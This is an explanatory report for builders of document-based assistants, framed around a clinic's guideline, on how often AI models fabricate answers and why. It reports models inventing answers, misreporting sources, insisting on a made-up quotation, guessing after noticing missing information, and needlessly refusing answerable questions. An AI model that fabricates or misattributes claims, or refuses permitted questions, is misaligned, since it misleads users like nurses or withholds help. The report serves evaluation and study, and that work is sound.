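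A model can be good at finding facts in a document and still invent answers that the document does not contain. GLM 4.5 Air and Llama 3.1 70B both correctly answered about 90% of the questions that a single document could answer. When the document did not contain the answer, GLM 4.5 Air fabricated one 3% of the time and Llama 50% of the time. A builder who tests an assistant only on questions that the documents answer would see no difference between the two. Model size did not reliably predict fabrication either. The largest Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, fabricated answers to 27% of unanswerable questions, far more than several much smaller models from other families.

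Longer inputs increased fabrication in most models. Between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, the rate rose for 19 of the 26 models tested at both lengths, and all 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens had higher rates there than at 32,000. The size of the increase was hard to predict. GLM 4.6 and Qwen3 Next had identical rates with 50 pages, but with 310 pages GLM 4.6 fabricated answers to seven probes in ten and Qwen3 Next to one in ten, although both models accept inputs of that length. *HELM Long Context* (Mai and Attia, 2025) points out that a model can accept a long input without using it well, and earlier long-context models failed even to find a single fact hidden in a long text.

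Roig reports that no model stayed below 10% at 200,000 tokens, but tested only 11 models at that length. Five models were still below 10% at 128,000 tokens, and Roig tested only one of them, Qwen3 Next, at 200,000. The other four include GLM 4.5, which did best at both shorter lengths.

The clinic's guideline, at 96,000 tokens, falls between the two shorter lengths Roig tested. If the software inserts the whole file, the results for 128,000 tokens are probably more relevant. If it inserts only ten passages, the model has less text to read than in any of Roig's tests, but its answer depends on the search finding the right passages.

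Questions that required combining several documents were even harder for many models. Qwen3 14B answered 83% of single-document questions correctly but only 44% of those that required tasks such as counting or comparing across documents. Roig counts these mistakes separately from fabrication because a wrong total may come from a missed document or bad arithmetic.

Roig did not test closed models, such as GPT, Claude and Gemini, whose developers do not release the weights. Most customised assistants run on closed models. The closest comparison is Dilmegani's *HALC-Bench*, last updated in August 2026. It has 204 questions about a figure that does not exist in the target document, and places long texts at the beginning, middle and end of the context window. GPT-5.5 avoided inventing evidence in 98.1% of cases, and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 96.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 81.4%, behind the Chinese models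 Kimi K2.6 (94.6%) and MiniMax M2.7 (94.5%).

Claude Fable 5 scored 100%, but its result isn't directly comparable because it was tested in an agentic set-up, in which a model can work through a task in several steps. The 1.5-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro is about three questions and could be due to chance, but the 17-point gap between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 is too large to be due to chance.

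The best closed models thus seem to invent far fewer answers about missing facts than a typical model in Roig's test. But the two tests use different documents and questions, and newer versions of these models have appeared since August.

### When the documents are silent

A model can also answer from memory when the documents have a gap, as GPT-4o did with the Berlin hospital's document. How models behave without any document is therefore relevant to assistants that use uploaded files.

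*AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests this closed-book behaviour with factual questions about business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers, launched this version in October 2026 after removing questions that had become too easy. It publishes three figures for each model. Accuracy is the share of all questions answered correctly. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so abstaining does not lower it. The "hallucination rate" is wrong answers as a share of all responses that were not fully correct, which also include partial answers and abstentions.

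Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. Out of 100 questions, it therefore answers 79 correctly and 79 − 67 = 12 wrongly. The remaining 9 are partial answers or abstentions. Its hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, which is 12 / (12 + 9), or about 57%. (The published figures are rounded, so the true value could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.) Reading this rate as the share of all Fable's answers that are false would overestimate its errors almost fivefold.

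Gemini 4 Argon has a hallucination rate of 4%. This is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not answer correctly, so its wrong answers make up at most about 4% of the total, compared with Fable's 12%. But Argon also answers fewer questions correctly. The three highest net scores, 67, 65 and 64, all belong to Fable 5.2 at different settings, so Argon's can be no higher than 64. With so few wrong answers, its accuracy is therefore at most about 66%, and it gives a partial answer or none to roughly a third of the questions or more.

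A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate can result from very limited knowledge. The third-lowest rate, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by current standards.

Which behaviour is better depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each wrong answer, which favours Fable. If each wrong answer subtracted four points, Fable would score 79 − 4 × 12 = 31, while a model with 50 right answers and 2 wrong ones would score 42. The clinic might prefer that model for questions about doses and Fable for general background.

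It is less clear how well a model's guessing from memory predicts what it does when given documents. Of the questions Fable 5.2 fails to answer correctly from memory, it guesses wrongly on more than half rather than leaving them unanswered. The earlier Fable 5, however, invented nothing in Dilmegani's test. The version and set-up differed, but a model that guesses from memory may correctly report that a document lacks the answer.

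### Why the rankings disagree

IBM's Granite 4 was among the best models in Vectara's summarising test and among the worst in Roig's. The three Granite 4.0 models that Roig tested fabricated answers to between 43% and 78% of the probes when given 50 pages of documents. A model summarising an article rarely has a reason to mention something absent from it, whereas the probes are questions about information that the documents don't contain. A model can therefore summarise the minutes of a meeting well but answer questions about them poorly.

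Longer answers also have more chances to include an unsupported claim. If each claim has a 1% chance of being unsupported, independently of the others, a summary with ten claims has about a 10% chance (1 − 0.99¹⁰) of containing at least one unsupported claim, and an answer with 30 claims has a 26% chance. This may partly explain why Gemini 3 Pro failed in 13.6% of its summaries for Vectara but in 31% of its responses on FACTS Grounding, where vague answers also count as failures.

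The tests also treat abstention differently. If a model replies that it cannot answer, Vectara leaves the reply out of the calculation, FACTS Grounding counts it as a failure, and RIKER counts it as correct when the question is a probe. AA-Omniscience does not deduct points for it in the net score, and the reply lowers the model's hallucination rate. The same cautious model will therefore rank higher on some tests than on others.

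The results most relevant to the clinic are those for questions the documents don't answer and questions that need long answers, because nurses will ask both kinds. A model that does well on only one kind may still be a poor choice.

### From a benchmark to one assistant

The benchmarks that use documents place the relevant text in the context window. A customised assistant often has to search for that text first, and a failed search can cause errors that no leaderboard measures. The tests also use their own instructions rather than those given to a customised assistant. They mostly reward agreement with the supplied text, so an assistant that repeats a target from an outdated guideline would pass.

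Some newer tests resemble real work more closely. Harvey LAB-AA v1.1, which Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, sets 120 legal tasks and checks the finished work against the source documents. A model gets no credit for a task if its work contains a single material hallucination, even if the work meets every other requirement. But a law firm's own files and questions will differ from those in the test.

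The mix of questions alone can change an assistant's error rate severalfold. In Roig's test, with 50 pages of documents and the temperature that gave its best overall accuracy, Llama 3.1 70B failed on 10% of the single-document questions that had an answer in the documents and fabricated a reply to 53% of the probes, which had no answer there. If it performed the same way for the clinic's nurses, it would fail on 10% of their questions if the guideline answered all of them, about 14% (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 53%) if one in ten had no answer there, and about 32% if half had none. The mix would hardly matter for GLM 4.5, which failed on about 2% of both kinds.

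## Why do errors remain when the right document was uploaded?

The clinic's assistant will sometimes be wrong even with the right guideline uploaded. The software has to extract the text and find the right passage, and the model then has to use that passage, keep to it and cite it correctly. Each step can fail, and the guideline itself may be out of date.

| What went wrong | What a nurse might notice |
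|---|---|
| The software did not read the file, or garbled it | General advice with none of the guideline's own wording, or figures that don't fit together |
| The search missed the passage | A textbook answer with a vague reference, or "the guideline does not cover this" |
| The model used a similar record | An exact figure, but the cited edition, year or drug is the wrong one |
| The passages did not contain the answer | A section number for one half of the answer and none for the other |
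| The model's memory overrode the document | A familiar figure beside a citation that gives a different one |
| The model read too much into the text | "Most patients" in the guideline, "patients" in the answer |
| The citation does not support the claim | A linked passage about something else |
| The document is wrong or out of date | Nothing, because the answer matches the document |

These signs are only hints. A wrong dose can look the same whether the search missed the right passage or the model misread it.

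### How small failures add up

Suppose the clinic's search finds the right passage for 92% of questions, as it did on the cancer guideline. Of the passages it gets, the model misreads 3%, and it gives a wrong answer in half of the cases where the search misses.

Out of 1,000 questions, the search finds the passage for 920, and the model gets about 28 of these wrong. It misses the passage for the other 80, and the model gets 40 of those wrong. That makes about 68 wrong answers, or 6.8%. If *s* is the share of questions for which the search succeeds, *m* the share of found passages that the model misreads, and *g* the share of misses that end in a wrong guess, then:

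error rate = *s* × *m* + (1 − *s*) × *g* = 0.92 × 0.03 + 0.08 × 0.5 = 0.0676

The misses make up 8% of the questions but cause 59% of the errors. A model that read every passage perfectly would still be wrong 4% of the time. Halving the misreadings would lower the error rate to 5.4%, while halving either the misses or the wrong guesses would lower it to just under 5%.

The 3% and the one half are assumptions, and both vary a great deal with the documents and the model.

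### Files that never reach the model

Some PDFs are scanned images with no text for the software to extract. An upload can also fail, or the software can cut off the end of a long file. If no error message reaches the model, it may write a plausible summary based on the file's name and what such documents usually contain.

*AI assistants often write confident analyses of documents they never received* (Hetzscholdt, 2026) describes these failures and cites a related test in which OpenAI removed the images from prompts and asked its models about them anyway. The o3 model answered confidently 86.7% of the time, compared with 9% for the newer GPT-5. These figures are second-hand, from an essay that Claude wrote and Hetzscholdt published. The improvement suggests that developers can train models to report that something is missing, although the test used images rather than documents.

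Garbled text can be hard to notice because most of the answer may be right. If the software shifts one column of a dosing table, the dose for one age group can end up next to a different age group.

Answering a question from old scanned financial records takes several steps. An analyst must find the right file, then the right table, line and column, and then check the figure against the table's totals. *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026) tests ten AI agents, which are models that can use tools, on this task with 70 questions about 1,435 scanned US Treasury publications from 1793 to 2024. The agents had a tool for reading the scans, but the weakest solved 16.7% of the tasks.

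*OfficeQA Pro* (2026) tests models on Treasury bulletins whose layout changes over the decades. Leading models correctly answered fewer than 5% of its questions from memory and 34.1% with direct access to the files, according to *Temporal Misgrounding in Legal RAG* (Cymbler, Guez and Fabre, 2026). But 62% of the questions need data analysis beyond basic arithmetic, so reading errors explain only some of the wrong answers.

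After each upload, the clinic can run a quick check by asking the assistant to quote a sentence near the end of the file and text from the middle of a table. This shows whether the software extracted those parts, but the search may still miss them when a nurse words a question differently.

### Searches that find the wrong text

The cancer guideline's 92% is not unusual. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) used a test built from a wiki about the video game Minecraft, with a search that also looked for similar meanings and matching keywords. For 700 questions that the wiki could answer, the search placed the intended passage in its top five results 91.0% of the time. The rate for arbitrary questions may be lower, because the team kept only questions for which a more thorough search had found the answer.

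Search does much worse when a collection contains many similar records. In November 2026, the AI company Seekr published a test with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements. It used two older open-weight models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. Sugue (2026), in *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval*, reports these results:

| What the model received | Llama correct | Qwen correct |
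|---|---|---|
| Only the correct statement | 95.0% | 92.5% |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0% | 87.5% |
| The results of a search across all statements | 37.1% of answered questions | 30.4% of answered questions |

Llama gave eight fewer correct answers and Qwen four fewer when statements from other years were added, although the correct statement was still provided. Qwen's drop could be due to chance. Seekr traced which source had shaped each answer and concluded that the models sometimes used a statement from the wrong year.

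The much larger drop in the last row occurred mostly because the search often selected the wrong statement. Those two figures leave out questions the models did not answer, so they are not directly comparable with the others.

Search is likely to fail in this way because two annual statements may share every heading and most of their wording, so the embedding model gives them almost the same vector. Cymbler and colleagues describe the same difficulty with successive versions of a tax law, which often differ by a single rate or threshold.

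If the clinic kept several editions of its guideline together, the main source of its errors could also change. If the search still found the right passage 92% of the time, but the model now got 15% of those questions wrong, as Llama did with the extra statements, the error rate would rise from 6.8% to 17.8%. More than three quarters of the errors would then come from questions where the search had succeeded.

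The cause of an error is not always clear from the wrong figure itself. In *GT-FENG*, Feng (2026) describes Claude Sonnet 5.5 incorrectly giving Oklahoma's income limit for parents on Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, as 41% of the federal poverty level. That figure matched both Iowa's current limit and two earlier Oklahoma limits, so the model could have confused either two states or two years.

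Feng compared 981 wrong Medicaid answers from nine models with other states' figures, and 58.6% seemed to come from another state. After Feng added federal figures and more of each state's own figures to the comparison, only 33.1% matched other states alone. Because the apparent source of an error depends on which figures are compared, a builder who wants to know what to fix should look at the passages the search returned, if the product shows them.

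### Passages that do not contain the answer

When a search fails, the model still receives some text, but not the text it needs. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines context as sufficient for a question if it supports a plausible and definite answer. For example, "Ali lives in Paris" is not enough to tell which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. The answer doesn't have to be true, so an outdated guideline can still provide sufficient context.

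Models from 2024 often answered wrongly instead of abstaining when the context was insufficient, and sometimes made errors even when it was sufficient. They also abstained less once they had documents. Gemini 1.5 Pro's abstention rate fell from 100% without documents to 18.6% with them, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 84.1% to 52%. Part of this drop was probably an improvement, since the documents answered some of the questions.

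However, blocking every answer that lacks sufficient context would be too strict. The leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of questions without sufficient context, mostly by drawing on their training, though some of the questions had only two possible answers.

DeclineCraft measures abstention more directly. Thakur and colleagues asked 27 models 300 questions about things the wiki covered only after March 2025, but retrieved passages from an older copy. They also checked whether the models might have learned the answers in training. Retrieving five passages raised the average rate at which models correctly said they lacked the answer from 17.1% to 56.4%.

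But the models still answered about 44% of the questions on which they should have abstained. When a model could request up to two more searches, correct abstention fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. The clinic's assumed rate of one wrong guess for every two misses lies between the failure rates in these two setups. That assumption may be too pessimistic for blood pressure, since a strong model has learned a good deal about it in training.

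More elaborate searching had a similar effect. When the team's software both rewrote the question and ranked the results a second time, correct abstention fell for all 12 models tested. OpenAI's file search tool does both by default. Abstention may fall because these steps bring in passages that look more relevant, which makes a missing answer harder to detect. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, first abstained on a question about a new creature, the Sulfur Cube, but after further searches it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

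Newer and larger models were no better than older and smaller ones at admitting a gap. Some models denied that the thing in the question existed. When asked how much protection copper horse armour gives, Qwen3 32B replied that the game has no such item, so it would give none. The armour exists and gives four points. A nurse who asks about a drug approved after the guideline was published could get the same kind of reply.

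A model may also detect that information is missing and answer anyway. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (2026) tested leading models on questions that lacked necessary information. The models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of these questions, and some detected in their written reasoning that information was missing, then gave a definite answer.

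Many real questions have several parts, and the document may cover only some of them. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B three-part questions with a short reference text that covered one, two or all three parts. One text stated that visa applicants pay a health surcharge and that family members have the same right to public healthcare as the main visa holder. It did not state what applicants get for paying the surcharge, so it doesn't support the tempting conclusion that healthcare is then free for the whole family.

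Without an instruction to stay within the text, Claude made an unsupported claim on 71% of the parts the text did not cover, and Llama on 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the text and point out gaps reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. The pilot had only 30 cases, all written by one person, and Claude Haiku 4.5 also served as the judge. A stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 5.5, found slightly more unsupported claims after the instruction (2% and 9%).

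### When the model has the right text but does not use it

A model can receive the right passage and still give the figure it learned in training. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested this on six models with 1,294 questions on subjects such as drug doses, news and Olympic records. When the document was right and the model's memory was wrong, the models still answered from memory in 4% to 7% of cases.

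The opposite error was far more common. When documents had been altered to give false answers to questions the models could answer correctly from memory, GPT-4o adopted the false answer 61% of the time and Claude Opus 31%. People who upload documents usually want them to take priority over the model's memory, so they may consider this the lesser problem, provided the documents are correct.

All six models are now old. Cymbler and colleagues tested 11 newer ones, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on figures from French tax law that the models could not reliably recall. When given the right version of the law, every model gave the right figure at least 94% of the time, with an average of 99.1%. By that measure, the clinic's assumed 3% for misreading is cautious for a single figure in a short text. But the models had little memory of these obscure thresholds and allowances, and Wu and colleagues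 found that models adopt a document's answer less often when they are more confident in their own.

Well-known facts may therefore still cause errors. In the blog post *It's Not a Lie If You Believe It*, shubhamg informally tested how often models "correct" a user who is right. Claude Opus 4.8 did so 63% of the time and Claude Opus 5 only 7%. The errors occurred mainly when the true fact had a better-known alternative, such as a more frequently retold version of a story. The test compared the model's memory with a user's statement, not a document, so it is weak evidence about uploaded files.

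Models can also fail to use information they can report accurately, even when there is no conflict. In *Reading Is Not Using*, Liu (2026) asked models to make investment judgements about a company and increased the unrelated text around its disclosures from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens. The models could still report a disclosed risk accurately when asked, but the risk no longer measurably affected their judgements. More capable models kept using the risk until more unrelated text was added, and repeating the risk in a structured form next to the decision restored its effect.

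The clinic's assistant might likewise quote the warning about ramipril in pregnancy correctly when a nurse asks for it, but fail to apply it when recommending a drug for a pregnant patient. A builder who tests only whether the assistant can find the warning would miss this error.

### Answers that go further than the text

An answer can contain the right names and numbers and still claim more than the document supports. This was the most common problem in the newsroom test by Hagar and colleagues, which used 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers on the legal fight over TikTok. They wrote five questions, ranging from a broad one about the main arguments for a ban to a request for testimony and data from one court case, with page numbers.

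Gemini and NotebookLM answered each question with 10, 100 and 300 documents. ChatGPT answered with only 10 and 100, because its projects accepted at most 100 files at the time. NotebookLM made errors in 2 of its 15 answers (13%), compared with 6 of 15 for Gemini and 4 of 10 for ChatGPT (40% each). The researchers suggest that citing a source for its claims keeps NotebookLM closer to the documents. But the difference could be due to chance, and the three tools did not all run on the same model.

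The team rated half of the errors as moderate and five, or 14%, as alarming. In one alarming case, ChatGPT described a possible ban as American retaliation for Chinese policy, which the cited document did not mention. More often, the tools removed the source of an opinion, as they did with the senator's. For journalists, the source of a claim can matter as much as the claim itself. Even when the tools used a cautious phrase such as "is seen as", they did not say who held that view.

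Only one researcher judged the answers, and the line between a fair summary and an overinterpretation is partly subjective. Mohammadi's pilot shows how hard that line is to draw. After the added instruction had nearly stopped the models from filling gaps, most of the remaining errors overstated the text. For example, "Many job sites prohibit bots" became an unqualified "no", and a test score that most programmes require became the score that the applicant needs.

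Claude Haiku 4.5, as judge, found unsupported additions of this kind in 2% of the covered parts of its own answers and 8% of Llama's. Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same answers and found them in 17% of Haiku's and 19% of Llama's. Sonnet, the stronger judge, agreed with Mohammadi's own labels on only 22 of 30 parts, and on rereading, Mohammadi found mistakes in both sets of labels.

Such errors can be more serious in a clinic than they look. If the guideline recommends a starting dose for most patients over 80 and the answer drops the word "most", the dose will be wrong for the patients the guideline excludes.

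### Citations that do not support the claim

Many tools cite a source for each claim, but a model can cite a real passage that doesn't support the claim. It may answer from memory and then cite a passage on the same subject. If the answer happens to be correct, a reader who checks only the facts will not notice that the citation is wrong.

Most tests of document reading grade only the final answer, so they cannot detect when a model answers correctly but cites the wrong part of the document. Researchers at Peking University and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory created CiteVQA, a benchmark that gives credit only if both the answer and its cited location are right. They call a right answer with a wrong location an "attribution hallucination", according to The Decoder's *AI models often give the right answers but point to the wrong sources*.

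Sometimes the assistant quotes text that is not in the uploaded document. In *Fabricated citations from Project documents*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, a ChatGPT customer describes uploading official documentation to a project with strict instructions to use nothing else. ChatGPT attributed an invented sentence to the files. When the customer replied with screenshots, it still attributed the sentence to "a different version", and only at the end responded that it was not there. One complaint can't show how often this happens, but users can easily detect an invented quotation by searching the file for the exact words.

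A subtler failure passes that check. *Deceptive Grounding* (Caruzzo, Yoo and Kim) describes medical assistants that present evidence about one drug as evidence about another. Every claim comes from a real document, so the answer can pass automated checks for invented content, faithfulness to the sources and genuine citations. If the clinic's assistant cited a trial of lisinopril, a related drug, as proof that ramipril works, the trial and its results would be real. A nurse would have to open the source and check which drug the patients took.

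### When the document is wrong or out of date

If the document contains an error, a model that follows it will repeat the error. One ClashEval question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic, for agitation. The reference answer was 30 mg, and GPT-4o gave 20 mg from memory. When the researchers changed the figure in the document to 45 mg, GPT-4o answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 300 mg, GPT-4o answered 20 mg again. Across the test, models were less likely to adopt a false figure the further it was from their own answer. A believable typing error in a guideline is therefore more likely than an absurd one to appear in the answer a nurse receives.

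An accurate document can also cover a different date from the one the question is about. The standard French corporate tax rate was 33⅓% in 2018 and has been 25% since 2022, both under the same article number. Cymbler and colleagues wrote 209 questions about less familiar figures that had changed in this way. When given only the current text of the right article, the 11 models answered 2.7% of the questions correctly, no better than the 3.0% they answered correctly from memory.

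That result was largely built into the test, because the researchers had removed questions that any model could answer from memory and nearly all those whose answer still appeared in the current law. The more informative result is that the models answered 98.3% of questions correctly when given the right version of the law. To supply that version, the team built a search that first found the relevant articles and then used ordinary software to select the text in force on the date in the question. The search needed the dates of each version, but the models did not have to choose between versions.

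Ordinary customised assistants may have no such step. If the clinic uploads a new edition of its guideline and leaves the old one in place, the two create the same problem as Seekr's statements from different years. Removing the old edition avoids this. If nurses also need to ask about past treatment, the clinic could keep the editions in separate assistants, or put the edition and its dates in every section heading so that more passages include them.

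## Do custom instructions make answers more reliable?

Instructions strongly affect whether a model answers, but they do much less to correct the answers it gives. Telling the clinic's assistant to reply "not in the guideline" when it finds no answer can prevent many wrong guesses, but it will also block some correct answers. Asking for short answers has made many models less accurate in tests.

Of the clinic's 68 assumed errors per 1,000 questions, 40 were wrong guesses after a failed search and 28 were misreadings. An instruction that cut the wrong guesses from 40 to 8 would reduce the total to 36. Even an instruction that stopped every wrong guess would leave the 28 misreadings, because an answer based on a misread passage still looks supported.

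### "Do not make things up"

Telling a model to answer only if it knows can work only if the model detects which of its statements are invented. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) gave DeepSeek-V3 this instruction and asked for Kalai's birthday. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. With the same instruction, they asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK". The correct answer is 1, but in ten attempts the model always answered 2 or 3. These are hand-picked examples from May 2025, so they don't show how often such an instruction fails.

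Some users complain on forums that assistants invent quotations despite such instructions. These anecdotes also can't show whether the instructions made invented quotations rarer, because they come from people who had the problem.

Giving the model a specific phrase to use when it doesn't know the answer has a clearer effect. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) tested 12 model versions (four small open models at three stages of training each) on 500 factual questions without documents. With no instruction, they declined to answer an average of 4% of the questions. When the prompt told them to say "I don't know" if they didn't know, they declined 55%.

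### "Answer only from the documents"

An instruction to use only the supplied facts can stop a model from filling gaps from memory. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) compares a strict prompt, which gives this instruction, with a permissive one. In one test, the researchers replaced the facts with a note that none were available, then scored six models from 0 to 1 on how closely their answers matched the correct ones. The average was 0.299 with the permissive prompt and 0.035 with the strict one, so the models had almost stopped giving correct answers from memory. A second strict wording lowered the average to 0.019.

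The clinic may want that. But the researchers point out that the test doesn't measure how much, if at all, the strict prompt makes answers worse when the search finds the right facts.

In Mohammadi's small pilot, a similar instruction also nearly ended such gap-filling. But these instructions do not always work. The Berlin hospital's assistant had one and still answered questions its document did not cover.

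When the document contains the answer, the model has no missing information to make up, so the instruction has fewer errors to prevent. Vectara's test prompt forbids inference and outside knowledge, yet the best model at the relaunch still hallucinated in 3.3% of its summaries. Vectara did not publish a comparison without these rules, so they may well prevent some errors.

### "Say when the answer is not there"

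Stressing more strongly that a model should say "I don't know" when the retrieved passages are insufficient leads to fewer wrong answers, but it also makes the model refuse questions it could have answered. *PrismRAG* (2025), a paper on answering questions from retrieved passages, tested two prompts that differed only in whether their steps stressed this instruction.

In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (*Nature*, 2026), Kalai and the same co-authors tested GPT-5-mini without documents on 4,326 short factual questions, once with an instruction never to abstain and once with no instruction about abstaining.

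| Test | Instruction | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passages | No stress on "I don't know" | 69.2% | 18.7% | 12.1% |
| Retrieved passages | "I don't know" stressed | 63.2% | 15.5% | 21.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, no documents | Never abstain | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5-mini, no documents | Nothing about abstaining | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

When the prompt included retrieved passages, stressing the option to answer "I don't know" prevented 32 wrong answers per 1,000 questions but also lost 60 right ones. About two in three of the extra refusals replaced a correct answer. Allowing GPT-5-mini to abstain prevented 559 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and lost only 58 right ones, because the model would have got most of the questions wrong. The clinic's assistant is closer to the first case because it usually has the right passage.

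The position of the sentence also mattered. All the *PrismRAG* prompts already had a very similar instruction in their shared task description, but repeating it among the steps nearly doubled the share of unanswered questions.

The clinic could check how often its own instruction causes needless refusals by using a method from *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (2025). The researchers first let models refuse, then asked the refused questions again with a prompt that required an answer. If a model answered correctly the second time, its refusal was needless.

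Some products tend strongly to answer or to decline even before a builder adds instructions. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini, when set up to search documents, declined to answer only 4 of 3,000 questions. CustomGPT.ai, a separate product from OpenAI's Custom GPTs, declined far more often. It declined 289 times, not counting questions planted to have no answer, and in 89% of those cases its search had returned no sources. The same instruction could therefore have very different effects in the two products.

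### Why models guess

Kalai and colleagues argue that models guess because the tests used to develop them reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so even a guess with a small chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most. Developers choose models and training methods partly by these scores, so they tend to select models that guess. The argument also applies to models with search, since guessing still scores better than abstaining when the search finds nothing useful.

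Their remedy is to state a confidence target, *t*, in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs *t*/(1 − *t*) points. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, answering has an expected score of:

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

This is above zero when *p*(1 − *t*) > (1 − *p*)*t*, which simplifies to *p* > *t*. Answering is therefore worthwhile only when the chance of being right exceeds the target.

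The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at a target of 0.5, 3 points at 0.75 and 9 points at 0.9. The 2025 paper gives 2 for the 0.75 target, which must be a slip. Suppose the clinic's assistant has an 80% chance of getting a dose right. At a target of 0.5, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.6 points on average, so it should answer. At 0.9, answering earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point on average, so it should abstain.

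The same arithmetic can help a builder choose between two instructions. In the *PrismRAG* test, stressing "I don't know" prevented 32 wrong answers but lost 60 right ones. This was worthwhile only if a wrong answer does more than about 1.9 times (60/32) as much harm as a right answer does good, which corresponds to a target of about 0.65. A clinic would probably set a higher target for doses and a lower one for background questions.

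### Do models obey a confidence target?

The *Nature* paper tested four leading models from late 2025 with stated targets. It also tested a simple check, in which the model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The table gives each model's score per 100 questions when a wrong answer loses one point.

| Model | No target stated | Target of 0.5 stated | Two answers compared, no target | Both |
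|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 43 | 46 | 52 | 55 |
| GPT-5 | 5 | 18 | 28 | 30 |
| Grok 4 | 2 | 22 | 21 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 | 14 | 14 | 17 |

Stating the target in the instruction improved every model's score. The models also abstained more as the target rose, but not nearly enough. At targets of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored below zero, so each would have done better by declining every question.

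For Grok and Claude, comparing two answers helped about as much as stating the target, and for the other two it helped considerably more. A nurse can do something similar by asking an important question in two separate chats and treating any disagreement as a warning. This would still miss an error that appears in both answers, such as one from an outdated guideline.

The smaller models in Moon's test hardly responded to the target. With a target of 0.75, they abstained on an average of 20% of questions. When Moon added a line allowing only an answer or the words "I abstain", the rate rose to 91%. Raising the target from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but with that line in place, abstention fell by 0.8 percentage points. It was already so high that it had little room to rise, but it also fell without the line, by 5.5 points, when it had plenty of room.

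Moon also told the models how likely their answer was to be right, so they only had to compare two numbers. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the target) to 1 (following it exactly), the models averaged 0.04. The added line made them decline more questions without making them apply the rule. A builder who sees many refusals after adding such a line can't conclude that the assistant is declining the right questions.

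*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) found a stronger response in Google's Gemma 27B, which abstained more often as the instructed confidence threshold rose. With no threshold stated, it answered whenever its confidence was above about 39%, a cutoff far too low for questions about doses. Models can also be too cautious. In the same research, according to Moon, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

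For the clinic, telling the model to give a fixed reply, such as "not in the guideline", when no passage covers the question is therefore probably more useful than telling it to "answer only if you are 90% sure". Checking whether a passage covers the question should be easier for the model than estimating a probability, though none of these tests compared the two instructions.

### Objections to the argument about scoring

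Scoring is probably not the only reason for overconfidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points to training on human preferences, which can reward confident and wordy answers whether or not they are right. Moon's results fit this explanation. After training on preferences, the four models' confidence in their multiple-choice answers rose by an average of 9 percentage points relative to their accuracy, which hardly changed.

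Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that real users rarely state a confidence target, and that sorting answers into right, wrong and "I don't know" ignores how serious an error is. They note that these categories suit a short factual answer better than a page of advice with one mistake in it.

OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, argues that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain when uncertain. That is true in principle, but abstaining only works if models are uncertain when they are wrong. The poor scores at high targets suggest that leading models are often too confident.

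Changing how a model is trained may work better than adding a sentence to the prompt. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for declining to answer during training significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. People who write custom instructions can't change the training, but they can choose a model that was trained this way.

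### "Be brief"

Giskard, a company that sells tests for AI systems, examined this instruction in its *Phare* benchmark (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025). *Phare* tested 17 models with questions in English, French and Spanish, some of them based on satirical articles. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions after an election. A model answered Italy and described a nonexistent secret agreement between the Italian and French governments.

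One experiment varied only the instructions, using several neutral wordings and several that asked for short answers. Three LLM judges decided by majority vote whether each answer was acceptable. Asking for short answers made a statistically significant difference in 11 of the 17 models and lowered their resistance to misinformation by up to 20%.

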